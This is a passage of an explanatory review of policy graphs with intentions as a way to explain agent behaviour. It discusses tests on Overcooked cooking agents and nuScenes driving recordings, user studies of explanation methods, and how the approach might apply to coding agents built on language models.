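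*Online Goal Recognition using Path Signature and Dynamic Time Warping* (2026) includes a measure that is very close to what policy graphs need. Positive predictive value is the share of inferred goals that are correct:

positive predictive value = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

For a policy graph, a true positive would be an attributed intention that the agent went on to fulfil. Expected intention is the graph's estimate of the share of attributed intentions that the agent fulfils, and the test would measure that share directly. It would also be easier to carry out than a test of goal inference, which requires knowing the agent's true goal. An observer can't know the true goal of an opaque agent, but can see whether the agent fulfilled an attributed intention, such as a cook serving the soup.

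## Tests on cooking agents and recorded driving

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested policy graphs with intentions on AI cooks in Overcooked, and Montese and colleagues applied the method to recordings of a car in city traffic. Overcooked is easier to study because the researchers trained the cooks themselves, knew what earned points, and could rerun the game when a result looked odd.

### Three pairs of cooks in five kitchens

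The 2024 version of the Overcooked study compares three pairs of cooks in each kitchen. The first pair learned together by trial and reward. The second pair consists of an imitator, trained only on records of human play, and a partner that learned to work with it. The third pair consists of a cook from the first pair and a cook that acts at random. The table shows each pair's average score over 500 episodes.

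| Kitchen | Layout | Trained together | Imitator and partner | Random and trained cook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Cramped, with one pot | 388 | 251 | 22 |
| Random 1 | Narrow corridors | 266 | 187 | 37 |
| Random 3 | Narrow corridors around a long counter | 63 | 82 | 1 |
| Unident_s | Two separate areas, with equipment at different distances | 758 | 102 | 4 |
| Random 0 | Two separate areas; the left cook has to pass onions and dishes to the right | 395 | 108 | 8 |

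The highest scores can't come only from deliveries worth 20 points each. In Simple, every soup occupies the only pot for 20 steps, and the cooks need at least two more steps to put in three onions. That allows at most 18 soups in 400 steps, or 360 points, but the first pair averaged 388. The scores may include points for actions before delivery, or add both cooks' points together. Either way, the imitator and its partner probably made six or seven deliveries per episode in Simple, fewer than the twelve you would get by dividing their score of 251 by 20.

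### How well the surrogates cooked

The researchers recorded 1,500 episodes and tried four descriptions of the states. The simplest covers what the cook is holding, the state of the pots and the next step towards each object. The others add what the partner is holding, where the partner is, or both. A surrogate agent for each description then took the original cook's place. These are the results for the imitator's partner:

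| Description | Change in score in Simple | Change in score in Random 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest | −61 | −108 |
| With what the partner is holding | −35 | −108 |
| With where the partner is | −25 | +1 |
| With both | −7 | +9 |

In Random 0, the surrogates scored nothing unless the description included the imitator's location. In Simple, they could score without it, but the simplest description still lowered their score by about a quarter.

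The surrogate test can be uninformative when the partner earns most of the points. In Unident_s, the imitator earned all of its team's points, and the other cook never reached a state where it could fulfil any of the listed desires. Replacing that cook with a surrogate lowered the score by only 11 to 14 points, but this small drop is little evidence that its graph is accurate.

Some of the published gaps also seem to be rounded. For the cook from the first pair, every gap is a whole percentage of the team's score (19.39 points, for example, is 5% of 387.87), so small differences between this cook's descriptions mean little.

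In Simple, the two extra predicates reduced the action entropy of the imitator's partner from 1.46 to 1.31 bits. They also reduced the random cook's from 2.57 to 2.54 bits, although the random cook's actions don't depend on anything in the kitchen. That drop must come from having fewer observations per state. The drop for the imitator's partner is five times as large, so most of it probably reflects a real response to the other cook.

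### How often the cooks had an intention

The researchers tested the desires to serve soup, start a pot and top one up, counting each pot separately. With a commitment threshold of 0.5 and the simplest description, the best result came from the right-hand cook of the first pair in Random 0. This cook had an attributed intention 77% of the time, with an expected intention of 91%.

This cook does everything on the list because its partner can't reach the pots or the serving tile. In the trained pairs in Simple, one cook mostly filled the pot and the other mostly served. The cooks that served had an attributed intention only about 15% of the time, although their expected intention was very high. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues explain that these cooks seem to spend most of their time idle.

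That explanation is incomplete. Without a time limit, a cook that delivers soup throughout the game should have a high intention value even while it waits. The low coverage probably comes from the algorithm's cut-off.

Coverage still clearly separated these cooks from the random one, which scored less than 0.1% in Simple.

Coverage and expected intention were less useful for choosing a description. For the imitator's partner in Simple, the curves of these measures across thresholds were better for the two descriptions without the partner's location, although these had the worst surrogates. In Random 0, the curves for all four descriptions were similar, although two of the surrogates earned nothing. Someone who has only recordings can't run a surrogate, so they could choose a graph that omits something essential without noticing. The curves did help in Random 1, where they were better for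 descriptions that included what the partner was holding.

### A blocked cook and a confused one

To look for ways to improve a graph, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues plotted the intention values of the imitator's partner over one run in Random 0. They found three stretches that the desires didn't explain:

- **Steps 40 to 70.** The cook had high intention values for putting an onion in each of the two pots, then chose one. The routes differ only in the last move, so the graph couldn't predict the choice. The researchers found that the cook used the pots in no particular order.
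- **Steps 200 to 280.** The cook had no attributed intention. Both pots contained soup and it needed a dish, but the imitator kept putting onions on the counter instead.
- **Step 300 to the end.** The cook stood by the serving tile with soup but didn't serve it. There was an onion on the counter in front of it, and it alternated between trying to interact with the onion and turning to face another way. This situation wasn't in the graph.

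The second stretch shows that a partner can cause low coverage. In the 2025 version of the study, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues report that this cook spent 80% of its time in Random 0 waiting for onions. An observer could add a desire to wait for supplies, but then any cook that stood still at the right moment would seem to have a purpose.

For the third stretch, the researchers suggest that the cook had learned to keep the counter clear, because onions on it get in the way of dishes, and that it became confused because it had never seen an onion there while holding soup. This is plausible, and they could have tested it by putting the cook back in the same position without the onion. They don't report doing so, or rebuilding the graph after finding these problems. They used the plot to locate the problems, but had to watch the game to find out what had gone wrong.

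### From the kitchen to the street

The driving study builds on Montese's (2024) master's thesis, *Policy Graphs and Theory of Mind for Explainable Autonomous Driving*. From the 1,000 scenes in the nuScenes dataset, recorded in Boston and Singapore, Montese excluded 150 without annotations, 15 without data from the car's internal sensors and five with incorrect positions. The remaining 830 contain about four and a half hours of driving. She describes the car as autonomous but also refers to its driver, so a person may have been driving for some or all of that time.

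Five of the eleven predicates describe the car's speed, steering, position in the lane, progress along the road and course at the next intersection. The other six record whether there are stop areas, crosswalks, traffic lights, pedestrians, two-wheeled vehicles or other objects nearby. None records the country, although people drive on the right in Boston and on the left in Singapore. The graph therefore doesn't distinguish a left turn in Boston, which crosses oncoming traffic, from one in Singapore, which doesn't.

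In the thesis, a graph with these eleven predicates has 2,153 states and 10,285 arrows. With about 33,000 frames, there are on average 15 frames per state and only three observed transitions per arrow, so many of the probabilities must be very uncertain.

The thesis also shows how an observer can revise a graph. In the first attempt, the car had an attributed intention only about 32% of the time. One problem was that the desire to avoid obstacles applied whenever the front camera detected any object, including parked cars and people on the pavement, yet the car rarely turned away. Montese restricted the obstacle predicate to objects within 12 metres and rewrote the desires. She also added a predicate for how long the car had been standing still, which raised the measured probability of driving on at a stop sign from 26% to 36%.

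After these changes, coverage reached 81% and expected intention was 95%. Much of the increase probably came from adding the desire to keep to the lane. The revisions made the descriptions more sensible, but the higher coverage doesn't mean Montese found the reasons for the more difficult decisions.

She also tested a simpler graph on new scenes, something the Overcooked study didn't do. She built it from 518 daytime scenes without rain and measured how well it predicted the car's actions in 58 others. The average negative log-likelihood of the actions was 77.8 per scene, or about 2 per step. If she used natural logarithms, the graph gave the car's actual actions a typical probability of about 0.14. Giving the ten possible actions equal probability would make each 0.10.

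Actions missing from the graph can strongly affect this average, because Montese gave them a probability of only 0.00001. The results for rain and darkness were similar or slightly better, and she concludes that the graph generalises to poor visibility. But a graph that predicts poorly in all conditions would give similar results too. The test didn't measure whether the car fulfilled its attributed intentions.

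### Safe and unsafe intentions

The later study by Montese and colleagues uses the same 830 scenes with revised definitions. Its safe desires are to keep to the lane, turn, change lanes, and slow down for traffic lights, stop signs and pedestrians. Its unsafe desires include accelerating towards a cyclist and failing to brake for pedestrians. With a threshold of 0.5, the results were:

| Desires | Coverage | Expected intention |
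|---|---|---|
| Any safe desire | 75.4% | 91.6% |
| Any unsafe desire | 6.2% | 85.9% |
| Any desire | 75.7% | 92.0% |

The graph supports an unsafe explanation of the car's driving 6.2% of the time, but adding the unsafe desires increased total coverage by only 0.3 percentage points. The graph must therefore also support a safe explanation for the other 5.9 points, or about 95% of the time that it supports an unsafe one, so we can't conclude that the car drove dangerously 6.2% of the time.

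The result also depends heavily on the definitions. In her thesis, Montese found unsafe intentions at most 1.4% of the time. The later study used the same recordings but added a desire to ignore stop signs, which alone has a coverage of 3.2%.

The result for traffic lights is hard to interpret because the data doesn't include the lights' colour. Montese and colleagues report that the car fulfils an attributed intention to slow down or stop at a light 83.6% of the time, and suggest that the light was usually green in the other cases. But the 83.6% covers only states where the graph gives a probability of at least 0.5 that the car will slow down or stop. In the thesis, the car braked in only 33% of the frames in which it approached a light at medium or high speed, and it may have braked for the vehicle in front rather than the light.

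There may be a copying error as well. The researchers give the same figure, 83.6%, for traffic lights, stop signs and pedestrians at crosswalks.

### Ignoring a stop sign for half a second

The desires to approach and to ignore a stop sign apply in the same states, those where the car is moving near a stop sign and no traffic light affects it. If the car brakes or stops before the next frame, it fulfils the desire to approach. Otherwise, it fulfils the desire to ignore.

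A careful driver might coast for one frame (half a second), brake for the next three and then stop completely. The first frame would still count as ignoring the sign. Pulling away after a proper stop could also count, because the car is then moving near the sign without braking. To find real violations, the researchers could check whether the car stopped at any point before it crossed the line.

At night, the car never had an intention to approach or ignore a stop sign. Montese and colleagues suggest that the car's vision may be worse in the dark, that the sign labels may be wrong, or that the night scenes come from areas without stop signs.

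With a threshold of 0.5, the definitions give the car at least one of these intentions whenever it is moving near a stop sign. It had none of them at night, so it was never recorded as moving near a stop sign then. Poor vision can't explain this, because the thesis method finds stop signs by comparing the car's position with a map. The car probably passed no mapped stop signs in the 99 night scenes, which contain only about 33 minutes of driving.

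### Using the future to explain the present

The predicate for the next intersection has a more serious problem. Montese works out whether the car turned from its path through the intersection, then copies the answer back to the earlier frames. A state described as "will turn left at the next intersection" therefore already contains the result. In the later study, lane keeping and turning both depend on this predicate, and the study doesn't describe any other way to calculate it.

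This makes the car's behaviour look more predictable than it would be to someone watching it live. It also makes the description depend on where the recording stops, because if the car hasn't reached the intersection by then, there is no later path to copy from. Turn signals would be a better source, because the car's internal sensors record them and people outside the car can see them.

The thesis's action labels also make some desires easy to fulfil. The thesis describes the state by the steering angle in the current frame and labels the action by the angle in the next frame, with the same threshold for both. A car that is steering left counts as turning left if it is still steering left half a second later, so high expected intentions for turns partly reflect how slowly a steering wheel moves.

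### Scene 1084

Montese and colleagues closely examined one scene in which the car joins a main road and starts moving into a lane on its left. Another vehicle then cuts in from the far left without signalling, and the car brakes almost to a standstill. The other vehicle stops merging, and the car completes its lane change.

The intention values didn't match this sequence at first. The car began to change lanes soon after joining the road, but the values showed an intention to do so only later. The researchers traced the delay to an error in the dataset's map, which was missing part of a lane divider. Without that line, the program couldn't detect that the car was crossing into another lane.

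The braking remained unexplained. At frame 14, before the other vehicle cut in, the car's value for staying in its lane was 0.993. At frame 20, when the car had almost stopped on the divider, that value was below 0.5 and the value for changing lanes to the right was 0.589, but the car then finished moving left.

The definition of a lane change may explain this. The car counts as changing lanes to the right if it is on a divider and steers right, but it might also steer right to straighten up after moving left.

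When the researchers asked why the car braked, the method's answer was that braking had a 20% chance of raising the intention value for a left lane change by 0.008. For accelerating to the right, the answer was a 20% chance of raising the value for a right lane change by 0.411. Neither answer included the vehicle that had just cut in. The researchers think the car was probably avoiding a collision, which wasn't on their list of desires.

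Adding that desire would require the graph to include the distance to the vehicle ahead and how quickly the gap is closing. The current predicate records only whether there are relevant objects ahead, so it does not distinguish a traffic cone from a vehicle cutting in. A desire to brake whenever something is ahead would also cover every routine slowdown in traffic.

### What the recordings lack

The Overcooked study had far more data than the driving study, and its data came from a few fixed kitchens instead of constantly changing streets. It also had two checks that the driving study lacks. Surrogates could take over from the original cooks, and a cook acting at random gave a baseline for the coverage of an agent with no purpose.

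The driving researchers could approximate the random cook by replacing the car's action probabilities in each state with its average action frequencies across all the recordings, then recalculating coverage. If this aimless driver still had an attributed intention 70% of the time, the real car's 75.7% would be much less impressive.

In both studies, the people who proposed the desires already knew what the agent was supposed to do, so the results don't show whether the method can reveal a goal that nobody expected. Researchers could test this by training a cooking agent with an unusual reward, such as points for keeping the counter clear, and giving the recordings to observers who don't know about the reward.

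## Whether people understand the explanations

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use coverage to estimate interpretability, but a program can calculate coverage without showing anyone an explanation. Even when coverage is high, a car's passenger might not understand the explanations, or know what to expect from the car after reading one. Researchers have to test the explanations on people to find out.

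The papers on policy graphs with intentions report no user study, which is a serious limitation for a method meant to explain agents to people. But some results from user studies of related methods probably apply to policy graphs too.

### Ratings and right answers

Researchers can test understanding by asking participants to predict the agent's next action or to answer questions about the agent, such as what its goal is. They can also give an agent a fault and see whether participants notice. The easiest method is to ask people how satisfying they find an explanation or how much they trust the agent.

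Unlike the other tests, ratings have no right answer. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that ratings measure only users' opinions, not whether an explanation is useful in practice. A simple, fluent explanation can satisfy readers even if it leaves out what they need to make a prediction. Readers who draw the wrong conclusion may never learn that they were wrong.

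In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) measured both. They trained agents to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man with one of four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. A hundred participants saw explanations of the agents' behaviour and had to pick each agent's goal, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

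| What participants saw | Correct goal | Rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| A video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| The rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| A sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| An image highlighting what influenced the next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Participants rated the sentences almost as highly as the video, although they hardly helped. Participants were confident or very confident in 220 of their 400 answers about the sentences, but only 21% of the "very confident" answers were correct. The expected rewards ranked second for accuracy and last for understanding. Their accuracy overstates how much they helped in general, because only the agent that tried to lose a life had negative expected rewards. Participants identified that goal about half the time, and the other three only about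 30% of the time.

The two explanations that covered the agent's future did better than the two about its next action. This result is encouraging for policy graphs with intentions, which can show where an agent's actions tend to lead. But the best explanation was a video, and a plan written as a list of predicates may be much harder to follow.

### Do people prefer purposes?

Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, asked 54 people to explain what a car did in short animated scenes. For each scene, the participants, who knew the car's destination, described its actions, explained why it chose them to reach its goal, said what had influenced it, and suggested changes to the scene that would have made it act differently. Another 382 people then rated 986 of these responses, excluding the plain descriptions.

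Raters preferred the explanations of purposes and influences to the suggested changes, but the effects were small (0.09 and 0.10). The best predictor of both perceived quality and trust was how much the rater thought an explanation was about the car's goals, desires or intentions. But the same person made all these judgements, and someone who likes an explanation may rate it highly on everything. Asking the writers to give a purpose is a less biased test, and it had no clear effect on trust.

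The researchers also found that 38% of the plain descriptions contained words that suggest a purpose. They take this as evidence that people naturally describe behaviour in terms of goals. But their list of such words includes "need to" and "have to", which could just as well refer to a traffic rule or an obstacle.

Half of the writers read instructions about a "self-driving car", and the rest read about a "car". The wording made no difference to the ratings, and Gyevnar and colleagues conclude that people accept explanations that cite a purpose equally for machines and human drivers. But the raters were always asked about a self-driving car, so we don't know how they would have rated the same explanations of a human driver's actions.

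The preference for purposes probably also applies to policy graphs with intentions, because these too explain observed behaviour rather than the workings of a program. But people wrote the explanations in this study, which didn't contain intention values. The researchers also leave open whether purposes help people predict what a car will do.

### Explaining by simulating alternatives

Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, developed CEMA, a method that can generate explanations of both purposes and influences. Suppose a self-driving car changes lanes after another car cuts in front of it and slows down. If a passenger asks why, CEMA works as follows:

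1. Go back to a moment before the lane change.
2. Simulate what could happen from there many times (100 in the experiments), varying what the other vehicles do. The car changes lanes in some simulations but not in others.
3. To find the purpose, compare the average results with and without the lane change, such as travel time and collisions. If the biggest difference is in travel time, the answer is that changing lanes gets the car to its goal sooner.
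4. To find outside influences, fit a simple statistical model that predicts from the other vehicles' behaviour whether the car changes lanes. If the other car's slowing down is one of the best predictors, CEMA gives it as a cause.

In the user study, 200 participants rated explanations of four driving scenes. For each scene, they saw ten explanations drawn at random from five by CEMA and 25 of the best-rated ones written by people. CEMA's explanations averaged about 3.3 out of 5. The human-written ones averaged 0.16 lower, but the difference wasn't significant. When the researchers didn't highlight which explanations came from CEMA, the gap was 0.22 and significant.

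Participants who answered questions about trust after reading the explanations trusted autonomous vehicles slightly more than those who answered before reading them. But only about one in six of the explanations came from CEMA, so we can't credit CEMA with the whole increase. The study didn't test whether participants could predict the car's behaviour. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025) describes a later method, AXIS, which adds language models to the simulations. Its evaluation includes a measure of action accuracy.

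An observer could use a policy graph to run CEMA's simulations, since the graph gives probabilities for both the agent's actions and their results. The observer couldn't simulate actions the agent never took, however. CEMA also compares results using the car's own rewards. An observer of an opaque agent can't see its rewards, so they would have to compare how often the agent fulfils each proposed desire instead.

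### Do explanations improve decisions?

Abeer Alshehri and colleagues ran three studies for *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)*. Their method explains a program's guess about an agent's goal by pointing to the action that best supports it. In the first study, three graduate students watched clips of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game, and marked the actions they thought were most important. The method's choices fully matched theirs in 11 of 15 scenarios when explaining why the player seemed to have a certain goal, and in 14 of 15 when explaining why it didn't seem to have another.

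In the second study, 65 participants saw the program's guess, and about half also saw an explanation. Those who saw explanations were better at predicting the player's goal. They also rated the program as more reliable and safer, but their ratings of its predictability were not significantly higher.

The third study was closer to a real decision. It had 280 participants, who judged where a ship was heading and whether to send the Coast Guard to intercept it. They were divided into four groups:

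- One group had no help.
- One saw the program's predictions.
- One also saw which of the ship's actions best supported each prediction.
- One saw all of this, plus what the ship would have done if it had been heading elsewhere.

People who saw only the predictions judged the destination less accurately than people with no help, and the researchers suspect that the first group trusted the program too much. Pointing out the action that supported a prediction made people even more likely to accept wrong predictions. Adding what the ship would otherwise have done reversed this increase and made judgements more accurate than the predictions alone did. Judgements were also more accurate than with no help, but that difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.1).

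Participants were about equally satisfied with the two kinds of explanation, so satisfaction ratings would not have shown the difference between them. The four groups did equally well at deciding whether to send the Coast Guard (p = 0.98). Yet people who saw the fullest explanation trusted the program more than those who saw only its predictions, which is a poor result for such an important decision because they did not decide any better.

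This suggests that explanations of a cook's actions should include what the cook would have done with another goal, for example "It went left. If it had meant to fill the pot, it would have gone right." A policy graph can't supply the second sentence by itself, because it only records how the cook usually behaves. The observer would need a model of how the cook would pursue the other goal, as in inverse planning.

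### Can people read a policy graph?

Liu and colleagues tested graphs made with their CAPS method on Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car must roll back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill. They showed 163 online workers a single frame, in most cases with a graph, and asked them to find the node that matched the frame. They then told the workers the correct node and asked them to predict the car's next action.

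| What workers saw | Workers | Correct node | Correct action | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPS graph | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |
| Earlier graph with pictures | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| Earlier graph without labels | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| No graph | 33 | – | 3% | – |

The paper's abstract gives 80% for CAPS and 10% for the next best method, but these figures don't match its table.

Without a graph, workers did far worse than the 33% expected from guessing among three actions. Most people probably expect the car to drive straight at the hill, so the CAPS graph corrected a mistaken intuition. It may have done better than the other graphs mostly because only it had written labels. The test also measured only whether workers could look up an answer, and a graph that is easy to read can still be wrong about the agent.

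Policy graphs with intentions also describe their nodes in words, so people could probably use a small one in the same way. A graph like the one in Montese's thesis, which has 2,153 states, is too large for people to read through. Most users would see only short answers taken from such a graph, and the CAPS study didn't test answers of that kind.

In a second study, students rated their confidence before and after exploring CAPS graphs and asking "what if" questions. For Mountain Car, confidence rose for 48% of the 44 students and fell for 18%. (The abstract gives 68% for the rise, which doesn't match the tables.) For a simpler grid task, 31 of 51 students started at the highest confidence level, but only 55% of those 31 correctly said how many steps the agent would need. All nine who started at the second-lowest level got it right. The researchers think the confident students relied less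 on the graph. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much the graphs changed anyone's confidence.

Teams of agents are harder to explain. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) compared separate policy graphs for each agent with a diagram of the whole team's work. The diagram shows which tasks must come before others and which agents do each one. Twenty participants answered six questions with each kind of explanation. On average, they got 4.25 right with the team diagrams and 3.1 with the policy graphs.

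Participants knew their scores before rating the two methods, but still rated the team diagrams significantly higher on only one of seven measures, completeness. The researchers suggest that people may have liked the policy graphs because the graphs look like familiar flowcharts.

In the second study, 21 participants read answers to questions about when agents do a task, why they don't do it and what they do next. The new method's answers, unlike the older method's, mentioned tasks that might have to come first or might follow. Participants made better predictions with the new answers and rated them higher on all seven measures, so ratings and performance sometimes agree.

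Boggess and colleagues point out that each agent's most likely sequence of tasks may not be part of the team's most likely plan. This problem applies to the Overcooked graphs, which describe one cook at a time. Each cook's graph might show fetching the dish as the most likely task, even if both cooks almost never fetch it in the same game.

### Goals that sound familiar

There is an argument that policy graphs with intentions don't need much testing on people. A person proposes each desire in ordinary terms, such as serving soup, and must know what it means, so any explanation that cites the desire should make sense to that person.

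This is plausible for a developer who reads explanations based on desires she wrote herself. Other readers know only the name of the desire. In the driving study, a car could fulfil the desire to ignore a stop sign by moving near one for half a second without braking. A passenger who hears that the car intended to ignore a stop sign will probably think that it drove past without stopping. The word "intended" can also mislead people, because in this method it means that the intention value reached the threshold, while a passenger may take it to mean that the car had made up its mind.

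An explanation can also be harder to understand than the desire it cites. Montese gives the easy-to-follow example of a car that stops because it has "a high intention to avoid collisions". But the driving study did not include that desire, and the method's explanation for the braking car was a 20% chance of a tiny rise in the intention value for a lane change. A user study should test explanations like this one, not only the clearest examples.

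People may also accept an explanation that gives the agent a familiar, sensible goal without checking it against what the agent does. When participants in the Ms. Pac-Man study saw only a sentence about the next action, they chose "survive" 144 times and "lose a life" 86 times, although each was correct 100 times. Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe an agent has a sensible goal, but say this needs more research. The desires in a policy graph are also likely to sound sensible, because the people who propose them usually know what the agent is supposed to do.

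Gyevnar and colleagues warn that after a crash, a company could talk about what the car "wanted" to do to draw attention away from the people who designed it. Even when the company means well, such language may encourage people to think of the car as more human than it is.

The ship study measured how often people accepted wrong predictions of a destination, but no published study appears to have done this for purposes taken from a policy graph. Researchers could show participants recordings of the agent with explanations, some of which name the wrong goal. They could ask whether the explanation fits, how confident the participants are, and whether the agent will fulfil the desire within the next thirty steps. The participants should have had no part in writing the desires. Repeating the Ms. Pac-Man test wouldn't help, because a policy graph with intentions names the goal and participants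 could copy it.

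## Agents built on language models

A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to act. In a coding agent, the model writes a command, and a program called a framework runs it and adds the result to a log. The model reads the log and writes the next command, and this cycle can repeat for hours. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues designed policy graphs with intentions for any agent an observer can watch, but no published study appears to have tested them on an agent built on a language model.

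*Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the framework SWE-agent fixed the same bug in Django, a toolkit for building websites, with two models. With Devstral Small, the agent found the faulty file, wrote a test that reproduced the bug and edited the file three times. It then repeated a failed edit twice, looked at the file again, made one more edit, ran its test and submitted the fix after 15 steps. With DeepSeek-V3, it edited the file once and submitted the fix after nine steps without running a test, and both fixes worked.

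### States that never repeat

A policy graph needs a small set of states that the agent visits repeatedly. A coding agent's next command can depend on anything in its log, including the user's request and every file it has opened. If we treat the whole log as the state, the Markov property holds for the agent's choices, because the log contains everything that happened earlier. But the log grows with every step, so no state occurs twice in a run. A shorter description lets states repeat but leaves out information that the agent may use.

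An observer who can query the model can estimate how likely it is to write each command by giving it the same log many times and counting its responses. *Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method. It compares 100 language models by the probability each assigns to the actions in a shared set of recorded runs, without running the agents again. This comparison shows how the models' choices differ, but not how the computer would have responded to other commands. It also requires the models' probabilities, which the observer of an opaque agent doesn't have.

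### What counts as the same agent

A policy graph also assumes that the agent's policy stays fixed while the observer is counting. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) offers some support for this. Across 345,667 runs from 21 benchmarks, it finds stable patterns of behaviour that belong to the model, after accounting for the task and the framework.

But the framework matters too. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, studied 64,380 attempts by 126 combinations of model and framework to fix real software bugs. Runs with fewer errors were more likely to succeed in 47 combinations and less likely to succeed in 48 others. The researchers explain that a long series of actions after an error may mean that the agent is stuck or that it is repairing its work, depending on how the framework organises the task.

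They also report that the choice of framework explains 64% of the variation in how run length relates to success, compared with 10% for the model family. This comparison favours frameworks because the study has 43 of them and only six model families. Randomly shuffled framework labels explained 33% of the variation on average across the features studied. Still, the disagreement about errors is a good reason to build a separate graph for each combination of model and framework.

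### What the agent relies on

The observer's description also has to include whatever the agent's choices depend on. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that turns a log into a graph of tool calls and the data passed between them. The graph can show, for example, that a command used a file created much earlier. This would help an observer choose predicates, but a model can also be influenced by text it has only read. If the user asks the agent to avoid slow tests, that request may affect a command hundreds of steps later without any file linking the two.

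### From a log to a policy graph

Ma and colleagues provide a useful starting point for describing a coding agent's states. They label each step by its kind of action (one of six), whether the previous step produced an error, and which third of the run it falls in. This gives at most 36 labels. A run of 40 steps would average about one step per label, and 500 such runs would average more than 500.

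Two changes would make these labels suitable for a policy graph. The labels include the action taken at the current step, which the graph is supposed to predict, so the observer should use the previous action instead. They also include which third of the run the step belongs to, which the observer can't know until the run is over, so this should be replaced with something known at that step. A predicate in the driving study had the same problem because it used the car's later path.

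Instead, the observer could record whether the agent has edited the program yet. Liu, Chen and colleagues use this distinction to sort actions into finding a fault, fixing it and checking the fix. A test run before the first edit counts as finding the fault, and one run afterwards counts as checking the fix. But these labels assume a purpose, and an agent that runs a test after an edit may be looking for a second bug. It is safer to record only what happened in the predicates and represent purpose in the desires.

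Suppose the desire is to submit a fix that has passed a test since the last edit. These invented figures show what a coding agent does once it has made an edit:

| State | What the agent does next |
|---|---|
| The last edit is untested | Runs a test 60% of the time (half of them pass), edits again 25%, submits 15% |
| The last edit failed a test | Edits again 90%, submits 10% |
| The last edit passed a test | Submits 80%, edits again 20% |

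Solving the equations gives intention values of 0.57 for the untested state, 0.51 after a failed test and 0.91 after a passed one. The values stay below 1 even without a deadline because submitting ends the run, so an agent that submits an untested fix can't try again. Running a test from the untested state raises the value from 0.57 to 0.71 on average. Under this method, the explanation would therefore be that the agent ran the test in order to submit a tested fix.

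That explanation could be incomplete, because SWE-agent's standard instructions tell the model to run tests after editing. The agent may test its work only because it was told to. An observer could check this by removing that instruction and seeing whether the agent still runs tests.

Long runs can also distort the counts. Liu, Chen and colleagues describe a run in which the agent made 183 failed edits to the same file before it reached its cost limit. Our graph has no predicate for repeated failures, so it would treat the last failed edit the same as the first. A predicate that distinguished one failure from several would help show when an agent is stuck.

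### Markov models of agent logs

Other researchers have built simpler graphs from the logs of language-model agents. Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, use a language model as the discretiser:

1. The model reads the logs and proposes categories for the agent's actions and the computer's responses.
2. It merges categories that mean the same thing, then labels every step with a pair of categories.
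3. Another program arranges the runs in a tree and merges points that tend to have similar futures. Two steps with the same label can remain separate states if different things usually follow them.

The last step improves on an ordinary policy graph because it can recover some of the history that the labels leave out, but it needs a lot of data. The researchers recorded 20 runs, each of at most 20 turns, on each of 12 machines in a security-testing exercise. One of the resulting graphs had 57 states, so each state had at most about seven visits on average.

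To make that graph readable, they cut it to seven states by keeping only the shortest paths to success. They admit their graphs don't show exactly why an agent made a check when it already had the information it needed. They plan to test whether people find the graphs useful.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) introduces TraceToChain, which groups similar steps into states and counts the transitions between them. Each run ends in success or failure. TraceToChain then calculates the probability of success within d steps. This probability is an intention value for the desire to complete the task, with d as the deadline.

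TraceToChain avoids probabilities of zero by adding one to every count. This can change the results considerably when there are few observations. Suppose there are 36 states plus the two endings, and the agent has visited one state five times, always moving to the same next state. The estimated probability of that move is (5 + 1) / (5 + 38), or about 0.14, instead of 1.

A more useful feature is a test of whether the previous state helps predict the next one once the current state is known. On 15 sets of artificial runs where the previous state did help, this test rejected the simple model every time. A test based only on how long successful runs took never rejected it, so a graph can predict success times well and still be wrong about the steps in between.

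The paper also suggests comparing repeated attempts at the same task. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on easy tasks and 10% of the time on hard ones, and half the tasks are easy. A graph that pools the tasks has a success rate of 50%, so it gives a 25% chance that two attempts at the same task both succeed. The true figure is 41%. An observer who finds a gap like this can tell that the graph has mixed different situations.

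In seven further tests, TraceToChain's predicted probabilities of success were within 0.053 of the results in runs it hadn't used to build its model. These runs were also artificial, generated by a Markov model. The paper acknowledges that these tests don't prove real agents' logs have the Markov property.

### Inferring a language model's objectives

*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) proposes a Bayesian framework for verifying and refining a language model's objectives. Bayesian methods for inferring objectives give a probability to each possible reward function instead of choosing one, which shows how much uncertainty remains. Like inverse planning, they depend on an assumption about how the model turns its objectives into actions.

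*The belief-action gap in language model agents* finds the single set of values that best predicts the model's actions. It uses the Boltzmann formula with the value of the next state in place of Q. If the agent chooses state X over state Y 73% of the time and β is 1, X's value exceeds Y's by ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. If β is 2, the difference is about 0.5, so the behaviour alone doesn't determine the size of the values.

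The method looks only one step ahead, so a high value for a state could mean either that the agent wants to be there or that the state leads somewhere useful. It also describes each state using the model's internal activity, so it can't be used on an agent whose internal activity is hidden.

### Language models that infer each other's intentions

During a conversation, an agent may need to work out what its partner wants. *Probabilistic Modeling of Intentions in Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (Xia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for this called stochastic theory of mind. Before the conversation, the language model GPT-4o proposes intentions the partner may have, typically three to five, and gives each a probability. After each thing the partner says, GPT-4o estimates how likely those words would be under each intention, and the framework updates the probabilities with Bayes'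 rule.

The framework then measures how confident the agent should be:

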